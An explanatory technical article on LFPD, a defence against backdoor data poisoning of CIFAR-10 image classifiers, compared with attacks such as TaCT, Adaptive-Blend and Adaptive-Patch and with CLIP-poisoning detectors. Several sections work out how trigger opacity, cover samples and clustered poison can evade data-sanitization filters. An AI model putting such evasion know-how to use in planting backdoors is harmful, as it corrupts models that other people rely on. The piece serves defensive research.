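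Comparing every pair of images takes a lot of computation. Jing and Baluja worked with the top 1,000 results for each search, which make about half a million pairs, while the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 make about 1.25 billion. LFPD avoids most of this work by comparing only images in the same training batch. In *VisualRank* (2008), a longer account of the search system, Jing and Baluja used hashing to group similar descriptors and skip most comparisons.

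### An opaque trigger

Suppose an attacker pastes the same opaque patch into two images, and a corner inside the patch is among the ten strongest in both. If the windows around that corner lie entirely within the patch, they are identical, so the distance between them is zero. The second-nearest window will normally show something else, so the match passes the ratio test easily. A patch with four such corners, each surrounded by a different pattern, would add four matches.

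Windows at the edge of the patch also contain some background. Let D be the typical distance between windows from unrelated images, and let f be the share of each window that the patch fills. The patch pixels are the same in both windows and add nothing to the distance, so the windows are about √(1 − f) × D apart. If the second-nearest window is about D away, the match passes only when √(1 − f) is below 0.5, so the patch must fill more than three quarters of the window.

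This usually rules out the outer corners of a square patch, which are often its most obvious corners. The patch fills only a quarter of a window centred on an outer corner, so the distance falls only to 87% of D. If the window is centred halfway along a side, the patch fills half of it and the distance is 71% of D. The useful corners are mostly well inside the patch, although an outer corner can still match if the two backgrounds look alike.

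The size of the window therefore matters. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 192 by 192 pixels turns a 3 by 3 sticker into an 18 by 18 square. A window centred on one of the sticker's inner corners, where four of its original pixels meet, is 64% sticker. That reduces the distance to 60% of D, which narrowly fails. If LFPD compared the original images, the sticker would fill at most 9 of the window's 400 pixels and would hardly affect the distance. Guo and colleagues expect other window sizes to give similar results but report no experiment on this, and the calculation suggests that results would differ for small triggers.

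### A blended trigger

An attacker can also make the trigger partly transparent. Let t be the trigger's pixels in a window, h₁ and h₂ the pixels of the two original images in the same place, and a the trigger's opacity, from 0 to 1. The two windows become

(1 − a)h₁ + at and (1 − a)h₂ + at.

Subtracting one from the other removes the trigger and leaves

(1 − a)(h₁ − h₂).

A shared trigger at an opacity of 0.15 reduces the difference between the windows by only 15%.

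The ratio test also depends on the second-nearest window. If the trigger covers the whole image, that window contains a different part of the trigger. Let T be the distance between two different parts of the trigger at full opacity. If the trigger is unrelated to the original images, the distance to a wrong window is about √((1 − a)²D² + a²T²), compared with (1 − a)D for the correct one. The table gives the ratio for T = D, which means the trigger has about as much detail as an ordinary photograph.

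| Opacity | Difference left between the matching windows | Nearest ÷ second nearest | Passes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85% | 0.98 | No |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.97 | No |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.71 | No |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.39 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0 | Yes |

Under these assumptions, the trigger passes only if its opacity is above about 63%. A trigger with stronger contrast can pass at a lower opacity. At 50% opacity, T must be at least 1.7 times D, which a bold black-and-white pattern might achieve. At 15%, the opacity of the Adaptive-Blend trigger in training, T would have to be almost ten times D. These figures are averages for unrelated backgrounds. Two images with almost the same plain sky behind the trigger could still match at any opacity, because h₁ − h₂ would be close to zero.

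LFPD may not select the trigger's corners. On a plain background, blending multiplies the trigger's brightness differences by its opacity a, and the eigenvalues depend on the squares of those differences. At 15% opacity, the smaller eigenvalue at a trigger corner falls to 0.15², or about 2%, of its full value. The image's own corners keep 0.85², or 72%, of theirs. A trigger corner therefore needs about 5.7 times as much contrast before blending to rank equally with one of the image's own. Most of the ten keypoints will come from the original image unless it is very plain.

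SIFT could help in some of these cases. If the trigger is at 15% opacity on two plain backgrounds, at grey levels 80 and 180, the raw windows differ by 85 levels at every pixel, a distance of 1,700. The only brightness changes in either window come from the trigger, and SIFT scales them to the same length, so the descriptors are the same. But SIFT's contrast limit might discard such a faint keypoint, and on a detailed background the image's own brightness changes would still dominate the descriptor.

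Guo and colleagues don't state the opacity of the blended trigger in their experiments, so this calculation cannot predict how many matches it produced.

### Repeated corners and unequal scores

The ratio test can also reject a perfect match. Suppose the trigger contains two identical black dots on a white background, far enough apart that each window shows only one dot. A keypoint on a dot in the first image then has two exact matches in the second, both at distance zero. Zero is not less than half of zero, so LFPD rejects the match. In practice, tiny differences might make the distances 10 and 11, but their ratio, 0.91, is still too high. A large checkerboard or a row of identical letters causes the same problem.

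Keypoints clustered around a single corner can have a similar effect. If the best window in the second image has a neighbour one pixel away, the two windows look almost the same, so the second-nearest distance is also small. An exact copy, at distance zero, still matches as long as the neighbour differs at all. If the windows include some background or the trigger is partly transparent, the nearest distance is no longer zero and the match is likely to fail.

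Lowe had a related problem when his database held several pictures of the same object, and he solved it by taking the second-nearest keypoint from a different object. LFPD cannot do this directly because the trigger's keypoints are not labeled. It could instead accept any two nearly identical windows as a match and use the ratio test only for the rest. This would help it match opaque triggers with repeated corners but would do little for faint ones.

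Repeated corners can also make the score depend on which image comes first. Suppose image 1 contains one dot, image 2 contains two identical dots, and nothing else in them matches. Starting from image 1, the dot has two equally good matches and LFPD rejects both, so the score is 0. Starting from image 2, each dot matches the dot in image 1 far more closely than anything else there, so both matches count and the score is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. LFPD's training formula includes each pair in both orders and adds the two scores, so the order of the images doesn't affect the result.

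## Training a model to group images that share a pattern

A similarity score describes a pair of images, but a filter has to keep or remove each image individually. Images with the same trigger match each other and form a tight group, so flagging images that resemble few others would not work against a backdoor.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used this weakness to defeat a filter that discards points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. They placed their poisoned points close together, so each point had near neighbours even when the group was far from the genuine data. Their attacks had no trigger and targeted linear classifiers. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% despite this filter and several others. An attacker who pastes one trigger into 300 images creates a similar group,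 even without intending to.

A defender could reverse the rule and flag images that match too many others, but harmless near-copies would cause false alarms. In an experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), a duplicate finder removed 5,275 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, more than 17 times the 300 triggered images in this example. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 286 CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates in the training set, almost all of them near-copies. Neither paper reports how many corners match, so it is unclear how many of these pairs LFPD would score highly. Group size might help distinguish triggered images from harmless near-copies, since few photographs have hundreds of near-copies, but Guo and colleagues did not test the score as a detector by itself.

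The attacker controls some of the training images, but the defender controls how the network learns from them. The defender can match images by their local features and add a training penalty when the network places matching images far apart in its learned features.

Other defences also change training to separate clean and poisoned images. Abbasi and colleagues describe ASSET, a 2023 method that makes a model behave differently on the two. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that guides them into different branches of a network. This defence reduced the success rate of an attack optimised to make poisoned features resemble clean ones from 80.84% to 1.90% on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, the resemblance depended on the attacker's training objective and carried over poorly to a network trained without it. Cover samples need no such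 objective, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

### The label term and the pair term

LFPD trains the network to minimise

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ d(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)).

The sum on the left is the label term. For an image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the network outputs a probability for each class, f(xᵢ), and L is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to yᵢ. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Ordinary training uses only this term, so setting β to zero makes LFPD's training the same as ordinary training.

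The sum on the right is the pair term, where φ(xᵢ) is the learned features of image xᵢ, d is the straight-line distance between two sets of features, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity score of images xᵢ and xⱼ. A pair with a score of zero adds nothing, however far apart its features are. If two images score 0.4 and their features are 5 units apart, the pair adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the sum. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the total is 4, which a β of 0.5 reduces to 2. If training brings the features to 3 units apart, the pair's contribution falls to 1.2.

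The formula uses the distance rather than its square, so each unit of distance adds 0.4 to this pair's loss however far apart the images are. Training therefore pulls two matching images together just as strongly when they start in distant classes.

The pair term doesn't push any images apart, so the network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same features. But the network could then no longer distinguish the classes, and the label term would rise.

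Bui, Ravi and Ramavajjala (2017), in *Neural Graph Machines*, used a loss of the same form for data with known links, such as social connections between bloggers. On a network of 10,312 bloggers, the link term improved one accuracy measure by a relative 6% when they trained on 20% or 50% of the data, but made little difference when they trained on 80%. Their links were real connections, whereas LFPD infers its links from corner matches, some of which will be wrong.

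### How cover samples pull poisoned samples out

Suppose a poisoned image shows a frog labeled "airplane", and a cover sample shows a cat with the same trigger and the correct label, "cat". The label term keeps the frog among the airplanes and the cat among the cats, while the pair term pulls the two images towards each other. The frog should end up near the edge of the airplane group, on the side facing the cats. Guo and colleagues rely on this effect to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

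A simplified network with only two classes, airplane and cat, shows how the terms balance. Let p be the probability it gives to "airplane" for the frog, and suppose that moving the frog's features one unit towards the cats lowers ln(p/(1 − p)) by one. The label term then pulls the frog back with a strength of 1 − p, and the pair term pulls it out with a strength of 2βs. They balance when

p = 1 − 2βs.

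With β at 0.5, a score of 0.2 leaves the frog at 80% airplane and a score of 0.4 leaves it at 60%. A clean airplane with no matches can approach 100%. This calculation keeps the cat fixed and assumes that the two images appear together at every training step.

In a real attack, the cover samples belong to several classes, so their pulls on the poisoned samples partly cancel, but each still pulls partly away from the airplanes. The poisoned samples also pull on each other, which should keep them together as they move. Without cover samples, those mutual pulls would tighten the group but not move it out of the airplane class.

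The cover samples that hide the poison from ordinary filters therefore help LFPD. An attacker could leave them out, but SPECTRE then finds much more of the poison. The pull also acts on the cover samples, so some may look unusual for their own classes.

### Choosing β

Guo and colleagues chose β by eye. They trained with β at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and plotted the learned features with UMAP, which compresses each image's features to two numbers. They report that the poisoned samples moved far away from the clean ones as β increased, and they used 0.5 in their main experiments.

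The distance between two clusters in a UMAP plot is not a reliable guide to their distance in the original features, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025). In an informal test described in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023), colleagues looked at plots of networks trained on handwritten digits. Three networks were more than 90% accurate and one was about 70% accurate, but the colleagues picked out the less accurate one only about half the time.

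The plots therefore show more reliably that the poisoned samples stopped mixing with the clean ones than how far they moved. A measurement in the original features would be more convincing. Qi and colleagues, for example, calculated silhouette scores of 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with at least 0.26 for the six earlier attacks. The same score at each value of β would show how much the pair term changed the separation. Guo and colleagues also report no detection rates for β at 0 or 0.2, so the plots are their only direct evidence of what the term contributes.

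A defender would find it hard to repeat this choice, because the plots use colour to show which samples are poisoned, and a defender wouldn't know that. The best β also depends on the training setup. Doubling the batch size, the number of images the network processes in one training step, doubles the number of label losses but roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The same β then gives the pair term about twice as much weight relative to the label term.

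### Which pairs count

LFPD's cut-off is the highest score between clean validation images of the two classes, and it keeps the pair term from drawing different classes together. Its strictness depends on the size of the validation set. With n clean images in each class, any two classes give n² pairs. If the pairs' scores were independent, a new clean pair would beat the highest of them about 1 time in n², or 1 in 2,500 for 50 images per class. The true rate could be higher because scores aren't fully independent, since one image with very ordinary corners can match many others. Ties lower the rate, because scores rise in steps of 0.1 and a new pair has to beat the old maximum. Guo and colleagues describe the validation set as small but do not give its size.

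The missing cut-off for images with the same label could also matter a lot, because around a tenth of all image pairs in CIFAR-10 share a label, including every pair of poisoned samples.

If LFPD ignores these pairs, the poisoned samples no longer pull on each other, but the cover samples still pull them out of the target class. If LFPD instead counts every match between images with the same label, chance matches with clean airplanes pull the poisoned samples back in. A batch of 128 that includes a poisoned sample would also contain, on average, about 13 other images labelled "airplane" but only 0.38 cover samples. If 3% of those airplane images matched the poisoned sample by chance, the inward pulls would be as frequent as the outward ones, though each inward pull would probably be weaker.

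LFPD could also set a separate limit for each class, using clean pairs within that class. Images of the same class tend to look more alike, so this limit would probably be higher, and fewer pairs of poisoned samples would exceed it. Counting every match best fits the stated purpose of the cut-off, because drawing clean images of one class together does not confuse the classes.

### How often triggered images meet

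LFPD calculates the pair term within each batch, so two triggered images affect each other only when they are in the same batch. Guo and colleagues don't state their batch size, but Qi and colleagues used 128 for the same kinds of attack. The table assumes batches of 128 drawn at random from 50,000 images, of which 150 are poisoned and 150 are cover samples. An epoch is one pass through the training set, or about 391 batches.

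| Type of pair | In the whole set | Average per batch | Average per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned samples | 11,175 | 0.07 | 28 |
| Two cover samples | 11,175 | 0.07 | 28 |
| One of each | 22,500 | 0.15 | 57 |
| All triggered pairs | 44,850 | 0.29 | 114 |
| All pairs | 1.25 billion | 8,128 | 3.2 million |

About 82% of batches would contain no triggered pair. Each poisoned sample would share a batch with a cover sample in about 38 of the 100 epochs for which Guo and colleagues trained. In the two-class example, this would reduce the average pull to about 38% of its full strength, so a frog with a score of 0.4 would settle at about 85% airplane instead of 60%.

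There are about 28,000 clean pairs for every triggered pair. Even if every triggered pair passes the cut-off, they will be the majority of the pairs that pass only if the cut-off rejects all but about 1 in 28,000 clean pairs. Under the independence assumption, setting a cut-off that strict would take about 167 validation images per class, or 1,670 in total.

However, LFPD may not need a majority. Suppose the cut-off were ten times less strict and let through about 1,140 clean pairs per epoch. If these were spread evenly over the clean images, each clean image would have a match about once in 22 epochs, while each triggered image would have one in about three out of four epochs. Triggered images would still be pulled about 17 times as often as clean ones. Clean matches would do more harm if they repeatedly involved the same few images, as they might with near-copies.

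LFPD could also choose its pairs more efficiently. Bui and colleagues build every batch from linked pairs. To do the same, LFPD would first have to compare all 1.25 billion pairs and save those that pass the cut-off. That is only about four times as many comparisons as random batches of 128 require over 100 epochs. The network could then train on all 44,850 triggered pairs in every epoch instead of 114. The saved scores would remain valid only if training did not crop or flip the images.

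### When images carry different parts of a trigger

These counts are for the case where any two triggered images share the whole trigger. TaCT comes close to this case because it uses the same patch throughout, but Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks do not.

In Adaptive-Patch, only about a quarter of the pairs of triggered images share a patch, so 300 triggered images would give about 28 useful pairs per epoch. The cut-off would have to reject all but about 1 in 110,000 of the other pairs for the useful ones to make up most of the pairs it keeps.

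In Adaptive-Blend, two triggered images share four of the trigger's 16 pieces on average, so the shared part covers only about a quarter of the image. If each image carries exactly eight pieces, two images share between three and five about 87% of the time and almost always share at least one.

Many of the windows that LFPD compares would cross the edges of that shared area. In an image enlarged to 192 by 192 pixels, each piece measures 48 by 48, and each window measures 20 by 20. If an image's ten keypoints were spread evenly, only about one would have a window entirely inside the shared pieces. The other image would also need a keypoint at the same spot, and the trigger would have to be strong enough for the windows to match.

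At that rate, most Adaptive-Blend pairs would fail even a low cut-off, but Guo and colleagues report almost perfect detection of this attack. Their triggered images may have matched better than estimated here, or something other than the pair term may have helped separate them.

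## Flagging outliers and removing their effect

After training, LFPD compares each training image with clean images that have the same label. This comparison may explain some of its success against Adaptive-Blend, where few pairs of triggered images should match. Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE have no known clean images to use. Qi and colleagues could still separate the adaptive poison from clean samples when they knew which samples were poisoned, and a clean validation set gives the defender part of that knowledge.

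### Measuring distance from a class

For each class, Guo and colleagues take the learned features of the clean validation images and calculate their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The average and the matrix define a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. LFPD gives every training image with that label the height of the curve at its features:

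p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−D²/2), where D² = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ).

Here n is the number of features, and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, which is larger when the class is more spread out. D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average relative to how much clean images vary in that direction. LFPD flags an image if its density p(x) falls below a threshold. Within a class, only D differs between images, so the images with the lowest density are those with the largest D.

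Suppose a network has two features, and clean airplane images average (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in each feature and a covariance of 3, so the two features tend to rise and fall together. For an image at (a, b), D² = (4a² − 6ab + 4b²)/7.

| Image | Features | Straight-line distance | D² | Density | Clean airplanes at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.017 | 28% |
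| B | (3, −3) | 4.2 | 18 | 0.0000074 | 0.01% |

Both images are equally far from the average, and neither has an unusual value in either feature. Image B stands out because one feature is high while the other is low, which almost never happens in clean airplane images.

Densities are harder to compare between classes because they also depend on |Σ|. Guo and colleagues mention a single threshold and use a network based on EfficientNetV2, which normally has 1,280 features. If one class has 10% more variance than another in every direction, the same density threshold lowers its cut-off for D² by 1,280 × ln 1.1, or about 122. With Gaussian features, D² for clean images would average 1,280 with a standard deviation of about 51, so the more varied class would have many more false alarms. A threshold on D² would avoid this.

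The paper once calls the detector a Gaussian mixture model, which usually means a sum of several Gaussians, but its formula uses one Gaussian for each label. If LFPD added up the densities of all ten classes, a frog image labelled "airplane" would look normal as long as its features were close to those of other frog images.

### When the clean set is too small

The formula uses the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist if a class has too few clean images. For example, with two features and only two clean images, at (1, 1) and (3, 3), all the variation lies along one line. The variance perpendicular to that line is zero, and since D² divides by the variance, any image even slightly off the line would be infinitely far away.

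*m* images vary in at most *m* − 1 directions. With 1,280 features, each class therefore needs at least 1,281 clean images. That makes 12,810 for CIFAR-10, which has only 10,000 test images. Even that many would give a poor estimate, because each class's matrix has 819,840 separate entries.

Guo and colleagues describe the clean set as small and optional, although LFPD needs it for both the similarity cut-offs and the Gaussians. If the set was small, they must have changed the calculation in some way they don't describe. They could have compressed the features first, as Activation Clustering does, or added a small constant to every variance. The choice of constant would then matter a great deal, because halving it doubles an image's contribution to D² in any direction where the clean images don't vary. They could also have ignored such directions, but LFPD would then miss poisoned samples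 that differ from clean images only in those directions. The tubes that Le and colleagues use in TED++ avoid the problem because they work with only five clean images per class.

### Keeping poison out of the clean set

The images assumed to be clean also have to actually be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens to five defences when some of these images are poisoned or mislabelled.

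| Defence | Measure | Bad images in the clean set | Result with a pure set | Result with bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUROC for detecting backdoored networks | 10 in 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate after repair | 8 in 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate after repair | 30 in 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
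| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on wrong labels | 20 in 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector far worse than random guessing, which would catch 50%. The other defences were less fragile. For example, MW-Net still beat ordinary training, which reached 69.99%, when a fifth of MW-Net's clean set had wrong labels. The abstract attributes all five failures to contamination below 1%, and *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) repeats this, but only the I-BAU test used contamination that low.

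Guo and colleagues don't report testing LFPD with a contaminated validation set. Its Gaussians would probably degrade gradually. For example, suppose that in one direction, clean airplanes have a standard deviation of 1 and poisoned samples lie 20 units from the clean average, so D is 20. If one of 100 validation airplanes is a poisoned sample, it shifts the average and inflates the variance, reducing D to 8.9. If five are poisoned, D falls to 4.3.

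The similarity cut-offs are more fragile, because each one is the highest score for any pair. If one validation image labelled "airplane" and another labelled "cat" both carry the trigger, their score can become the cut-off. LFPD then ignores every airplane–cat pair that scores no higher, including most of the pairs it needs to detect poisoned images.

A defender can't safely draw the clean set at random from the suspect data. If 0.3% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 26% chance of including at least one poisoned image, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 95% chance.

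Checking images by eye helps with some attacks. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators inspect sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in which 10% were poisoned. The annotators missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed both the image and the label, but more than 86% when only the image had been changed. Annotators checking LFPD's clean set would therefore probably catch most poisoned samples, which are mislabeled, but miss many cover samples, which are correctly labeled.

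META-SIFT chooses the clean set automatically. A model trained on clean images should have a high loss on poisoned ones, so META-SIFT looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Because trying every split would take too long, a small second network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss, and the method updates the weights and the model in turn. It does this five times, averages the weights over randomly altered copies of the images, and takes the highest-weighted images from each class.

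In each of twelve attack settings on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT chose 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. The frequency detector caught 88.54% of BadNets samples with a set chosen this way, 89.27% with a set known to be clean, and 44.88% with a random set.

These results may not carry over to LFPD. The twelve settings did not include TaCT or Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks. A cover sample with a faint trigger and the correct label may have a low loss, so META-SIFT could select it. Zeng and colleagues suspect that their method tends to select images that are more consistent than a random clean sample. A Gaussian fitted to such images would underestimate the normal variation and flag too many clean images. 1,000 images is also only 100 per class, far fewer than the 1,281 that a full covariance matrix needs.

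Later defences also try to obtain clean images from the suspect data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to help pick clean images. An image is suspicious if CLIP gives its label a low probability, or if a network trained on the suspect data gives that label an unusually high one. The attack success rate ended at 20% or less in 23 tests when existing defences used 5% of the training set as known clean data, and in 35 tests when they used images picked from the whole poisoned set. Much of that gain may come from having more images, since only 25 tests reached that level when the images were picked from a tenth of the poisoned set.

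Han and colleagues argue that anyone who inspects images carefully enough to confirm clean ones will probably find a few poisoned ones too. Their method uses both kinds of verified image to classify a new image by a weighted vote, giving more weight to the images most similar to it. For example, suppose a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to a verified poisoned image and 0.6 to a verified clean one. With a scale setting of 10, the weights are e⁹ and e⁶, about 20 to 1, so the vote is 95% for poisoned. The method doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, so it can work with very few examples. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of three attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. All the attacks in the study left the labels correct, so the results give little evidence of how well the method detects relabelled images with cover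 samples.

### Scores based on nearby images

A defender can also work without a clean set by measuring how densely other images surround a given image in the learned features. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CLIP models. The paper calls its methods "local" in the sense of using nearby images in the learned features, whereas in LFPD the word refers to small areas within an image.

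CLIP learns by placing each image close to its caption. Its training data have no class labels, so it isn't possible to fit a separate Gaussian to each class. The researchers used 2.3 million captioned images from CC3M, a dataset collected from the web. In one attack, they added a 16-by-16-pixel patch to about 230 of the images (0.01%) and gave them captions about bananas. The trained model classified every test image with the patch as a banana.

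To find the poisoned images, they drew random batches of 2,048 images and looked at each image's *k* nearest neighbours, usually 16. They compared four scores:

- k-dist is the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour.
- SLOF divides an image's k-dist by that of each neighbour and averages the results. If an image's k-dist is 0.8 and each neighbour's is 0.4, SLOF is 2. An image whose surroundings are as crowded as its neighbours' scores about 1.
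- DAO also raises each ratio to a power, which is the estimated number of dimensions in which the data spread out around that neighbour. With five dimensions, the ratio of 2 becomes 2⁵, or 32.
- LID is the estimated number of dimensions around the image itself, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

The table shows the AUROC for the patch attack at different poisoning rates. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

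| Poisoning rate | Average poisoned images per batch | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99.29% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 69.82% |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00% | 99.87% | 99.66% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 63.00% | 64.88% | 1.18% |
| 10%, with *k* = 256 | 205 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.00% |

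At poisoning rates of 1% and above, LID ranks nearly every poisoned image as less suspicious than nearly every clean one. Reversing the score would fix this, but a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell when to reverse it.

The other scores work even though images with the same trigger form a group, which Koh and colleagues exploited to evade a nearest-neighbour filter. Random batches break up the group. In the whole dataset, each of the 230 poisoned images could have 16 others as its nearest neighbours, but a batch usually contains at most one, surrounded by distant clean images. At a 10% poisoning rate, a batch contains enough poisoned images to fill a neighbourhood of 16 but not one of 256. This can't be the full explanation, because batches at 1% and 5% also contain more than 16 poisoned images, and k-dist and SLOF still rank them almost perfectly.

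These results are for a ResNet-50 image network. The scores were less reliable with a vision transformer. When the poisoned images kept their own captions, k-dist had an AUROC of only 69.22%, although that attack succeeded just 19% of the time.

With 150 poisoned samples and 150 cover samples in CIFAR-10, a batch of 2,048 would contain about six of each, so the poisoning rate would not be a problem for LFPD. But a density score needs poisoned samples to lie apart from clean images, and cover samples reduce that separation. Huang and colleagues did not test any attack that uses cover samples. If LFPD's pair term restored the separation, a density score could replace the Gaussian and its covariance matrix, and the defender would need clean images only to set the similarity cut-offs. Neither paper tests the pair term with a density score.

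The density scores also led Huang and colleagues to a problem that no attacker had planted. When they ranked the original CC3M images by DAO, the top results included placeholders for images no longer available online and 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. They then searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image to that caption, and found one that worked on 92.38% of test images with their own model and 98.92% with a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset.

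Such a search might find a powerful pattern for any caption, so the researchers repeated it twice for great white sharks. Those patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images. This supports their view that the cake pictures had created an accidental backdoor, but the comparison wasn't quite equal because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random pixels.

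### Unlearning the flagged images

Instead of training a new network, as Spectral Signatures does, LFPD fine-tunes its existing one to minimise

Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − Σ wⱼ L(f(xⱼ), yⱼ),

where the sum on the left covers the images it kept and the sum on the right covers the flagged ones. L is the same cross-entropy as before, so the network continues to learn the labels of the kept images. The minus sign reverses the lesson for the flagged images. If LFPD flags a frog labelled "airplane", fine-tuning lowers the probability that the network gives to "airplane" for that picture.

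The weight wⱼ stops the process by changing from 1 to 0 once the network predicts any label other than the flagged one. Without it, fine-tuning could keep lowering the total forever, because −ln p has no upper limit. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the loss by 4.6, as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01, and this might reduce the network's accuracy on the kept images. With ten classes, the prediction changes when p is between 0.5 and 0.1. If the network later predicts the flagged label again, the weight returns to 1.

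The network only has to stop classifying the picture as an airplane; it doesn't have to learn that the picture shows a frog. Because the poisoned samples share a trigger, weakening the link between the trigger and "airplane" should change the prediction for many of them at once. Any cover samples among the kept images help, since training on their labels teaches the network to ignore the trigger.

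Unlearning may stop too early if the attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time. Suppose the content of an image contributes −5 to the log-odds of "airplane", ln(p/(1 − p)), and the faint training trigger contributes +10. The total is +5, so the network predicts "airplane". Unlearning can stop once the trigger's contribution drops just below 5. If the test-time trigger has twice the effect of the faint one, it still contributes almost 10, and the network still gives "airplane" a probability of about 99%. Guo and colleagues measured the adaptive attacks only with the trigger used in training, so their results don't rule this out.

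Missed poisoned samples may also do more harm when training continues on the existing network than when a new network is trained from scratch. They stay among the kept images, so training with the ordinary loss reinforces the backdoor that the existing network has already learned. A new network would have to learn the backdoor from those few samples alone.

A filter that wrongly flags a clean image loses one training example, whereas LFPD trains the network to get that image wrong. If LFPD flagged all 150 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10 and 3% of the clean images, roughly ten out of every eleven flagged images would be clean.

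*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) presents a defence that deliberately unlearns clean images. This strengthens the backdoor relative to what the network has learned about clean images, which makes the poisoned samples easier to identify. LFPD, however, needs a network that still works afterwards.

When Guo and colleagues applied their unlearning step to images flagged by other filters, the network's resulting accuracy was close to the share of clean images the filter had not flagged. One filter wrongly flagged 25% of the clean images, and accuracy fell to 75%. Another flagged 99% of them, and accuracy fell to 0.9%, well below the 10% expected from random guessing, because fine-tuning had taught the network to avoid the correct labels. A likely reason for this pattern is that the network can't unlearn an image without also changing its predictions for similar ones.

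A defender who expects many false alarms would do better to discard the flagged images and retrain. Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of CC3M images with the highest DAO scores, nearly all of them clean, and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%.

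## What the published test measured

Guo and colleagues tested LFPD on one dataset, with one network and three attacks. LFPD found every poisoned sample in all three attacks, while most rival defences did little better than guessing. The image ranking that produced this result looks very good, but the test doesn't show how much of the ranking's quality comes from matching corners.

### The attacks and the rivals

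The test used the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network, based on EfficientNetV2, needs larger inputs than the ResNets common in this field, so the researchers enlarged the images from 32 by 32 to 192 by 192 pixels. The TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks each used 150 poisoned samples and 150 cover samples, with "airplane" as the target class. In TaCT, the poisoned samples were cars.

Using half as many cover samples as the original Adaptive-Patch attack should make the poison easier for ordinary filters to find, but it also gives LFPD fewer matches.

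Without a defence, TaCT succeeded on 86.4% of triggered test images, Adaptive-Blend on 84.4% and Adaptive-Patch on 66.1%. A network trained on clean data scored 2.5% on the same measure. The paper's formula for the attack success rate counts triggered images that the network still classifies correctly. This must be a mistake, because a clean network would then score far higher than 2.5%.

The five other defences were Beatrix and CCA-UD, which look for unusual patterns or groups in the learned features, and PIPD, FCT and Confusion Training. Guo and colleagues used the default settings in each method's official code, except for the threshold, which they chose by the same rule for all six defences. The table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

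| Defence | TaCT | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.6% |
| CCA-UD | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PIPD | 90.0% / 59.1% | 100% / 99.2% | 85.3% / 81.6% |
| FCT | 100% / 91.7% | 85.3% / 80.6% | 28.6% / 24.7% |
| Confusion Training | 100% / 0% | 78.6% / 58.9% | 66.0% / 28.1% |
| LFPD | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.2% |

They then applied LFPD's unlearning step to the images each defence had flagged. The next table gives the network's accuracy on clean test images, then the attack success rate.

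| Defence | TaCT | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% / 86.4% | 93.7% / 84.4% | 92.7% / 66.1% |
| Beatrix | 93.7% / 86.5% | 93.7% / 80.3% | 92.9% / 65.2% |
| CCA-UD | 93.7% / 86.0% | 93.7% / 80.3% | 93.0% / 65.0% |
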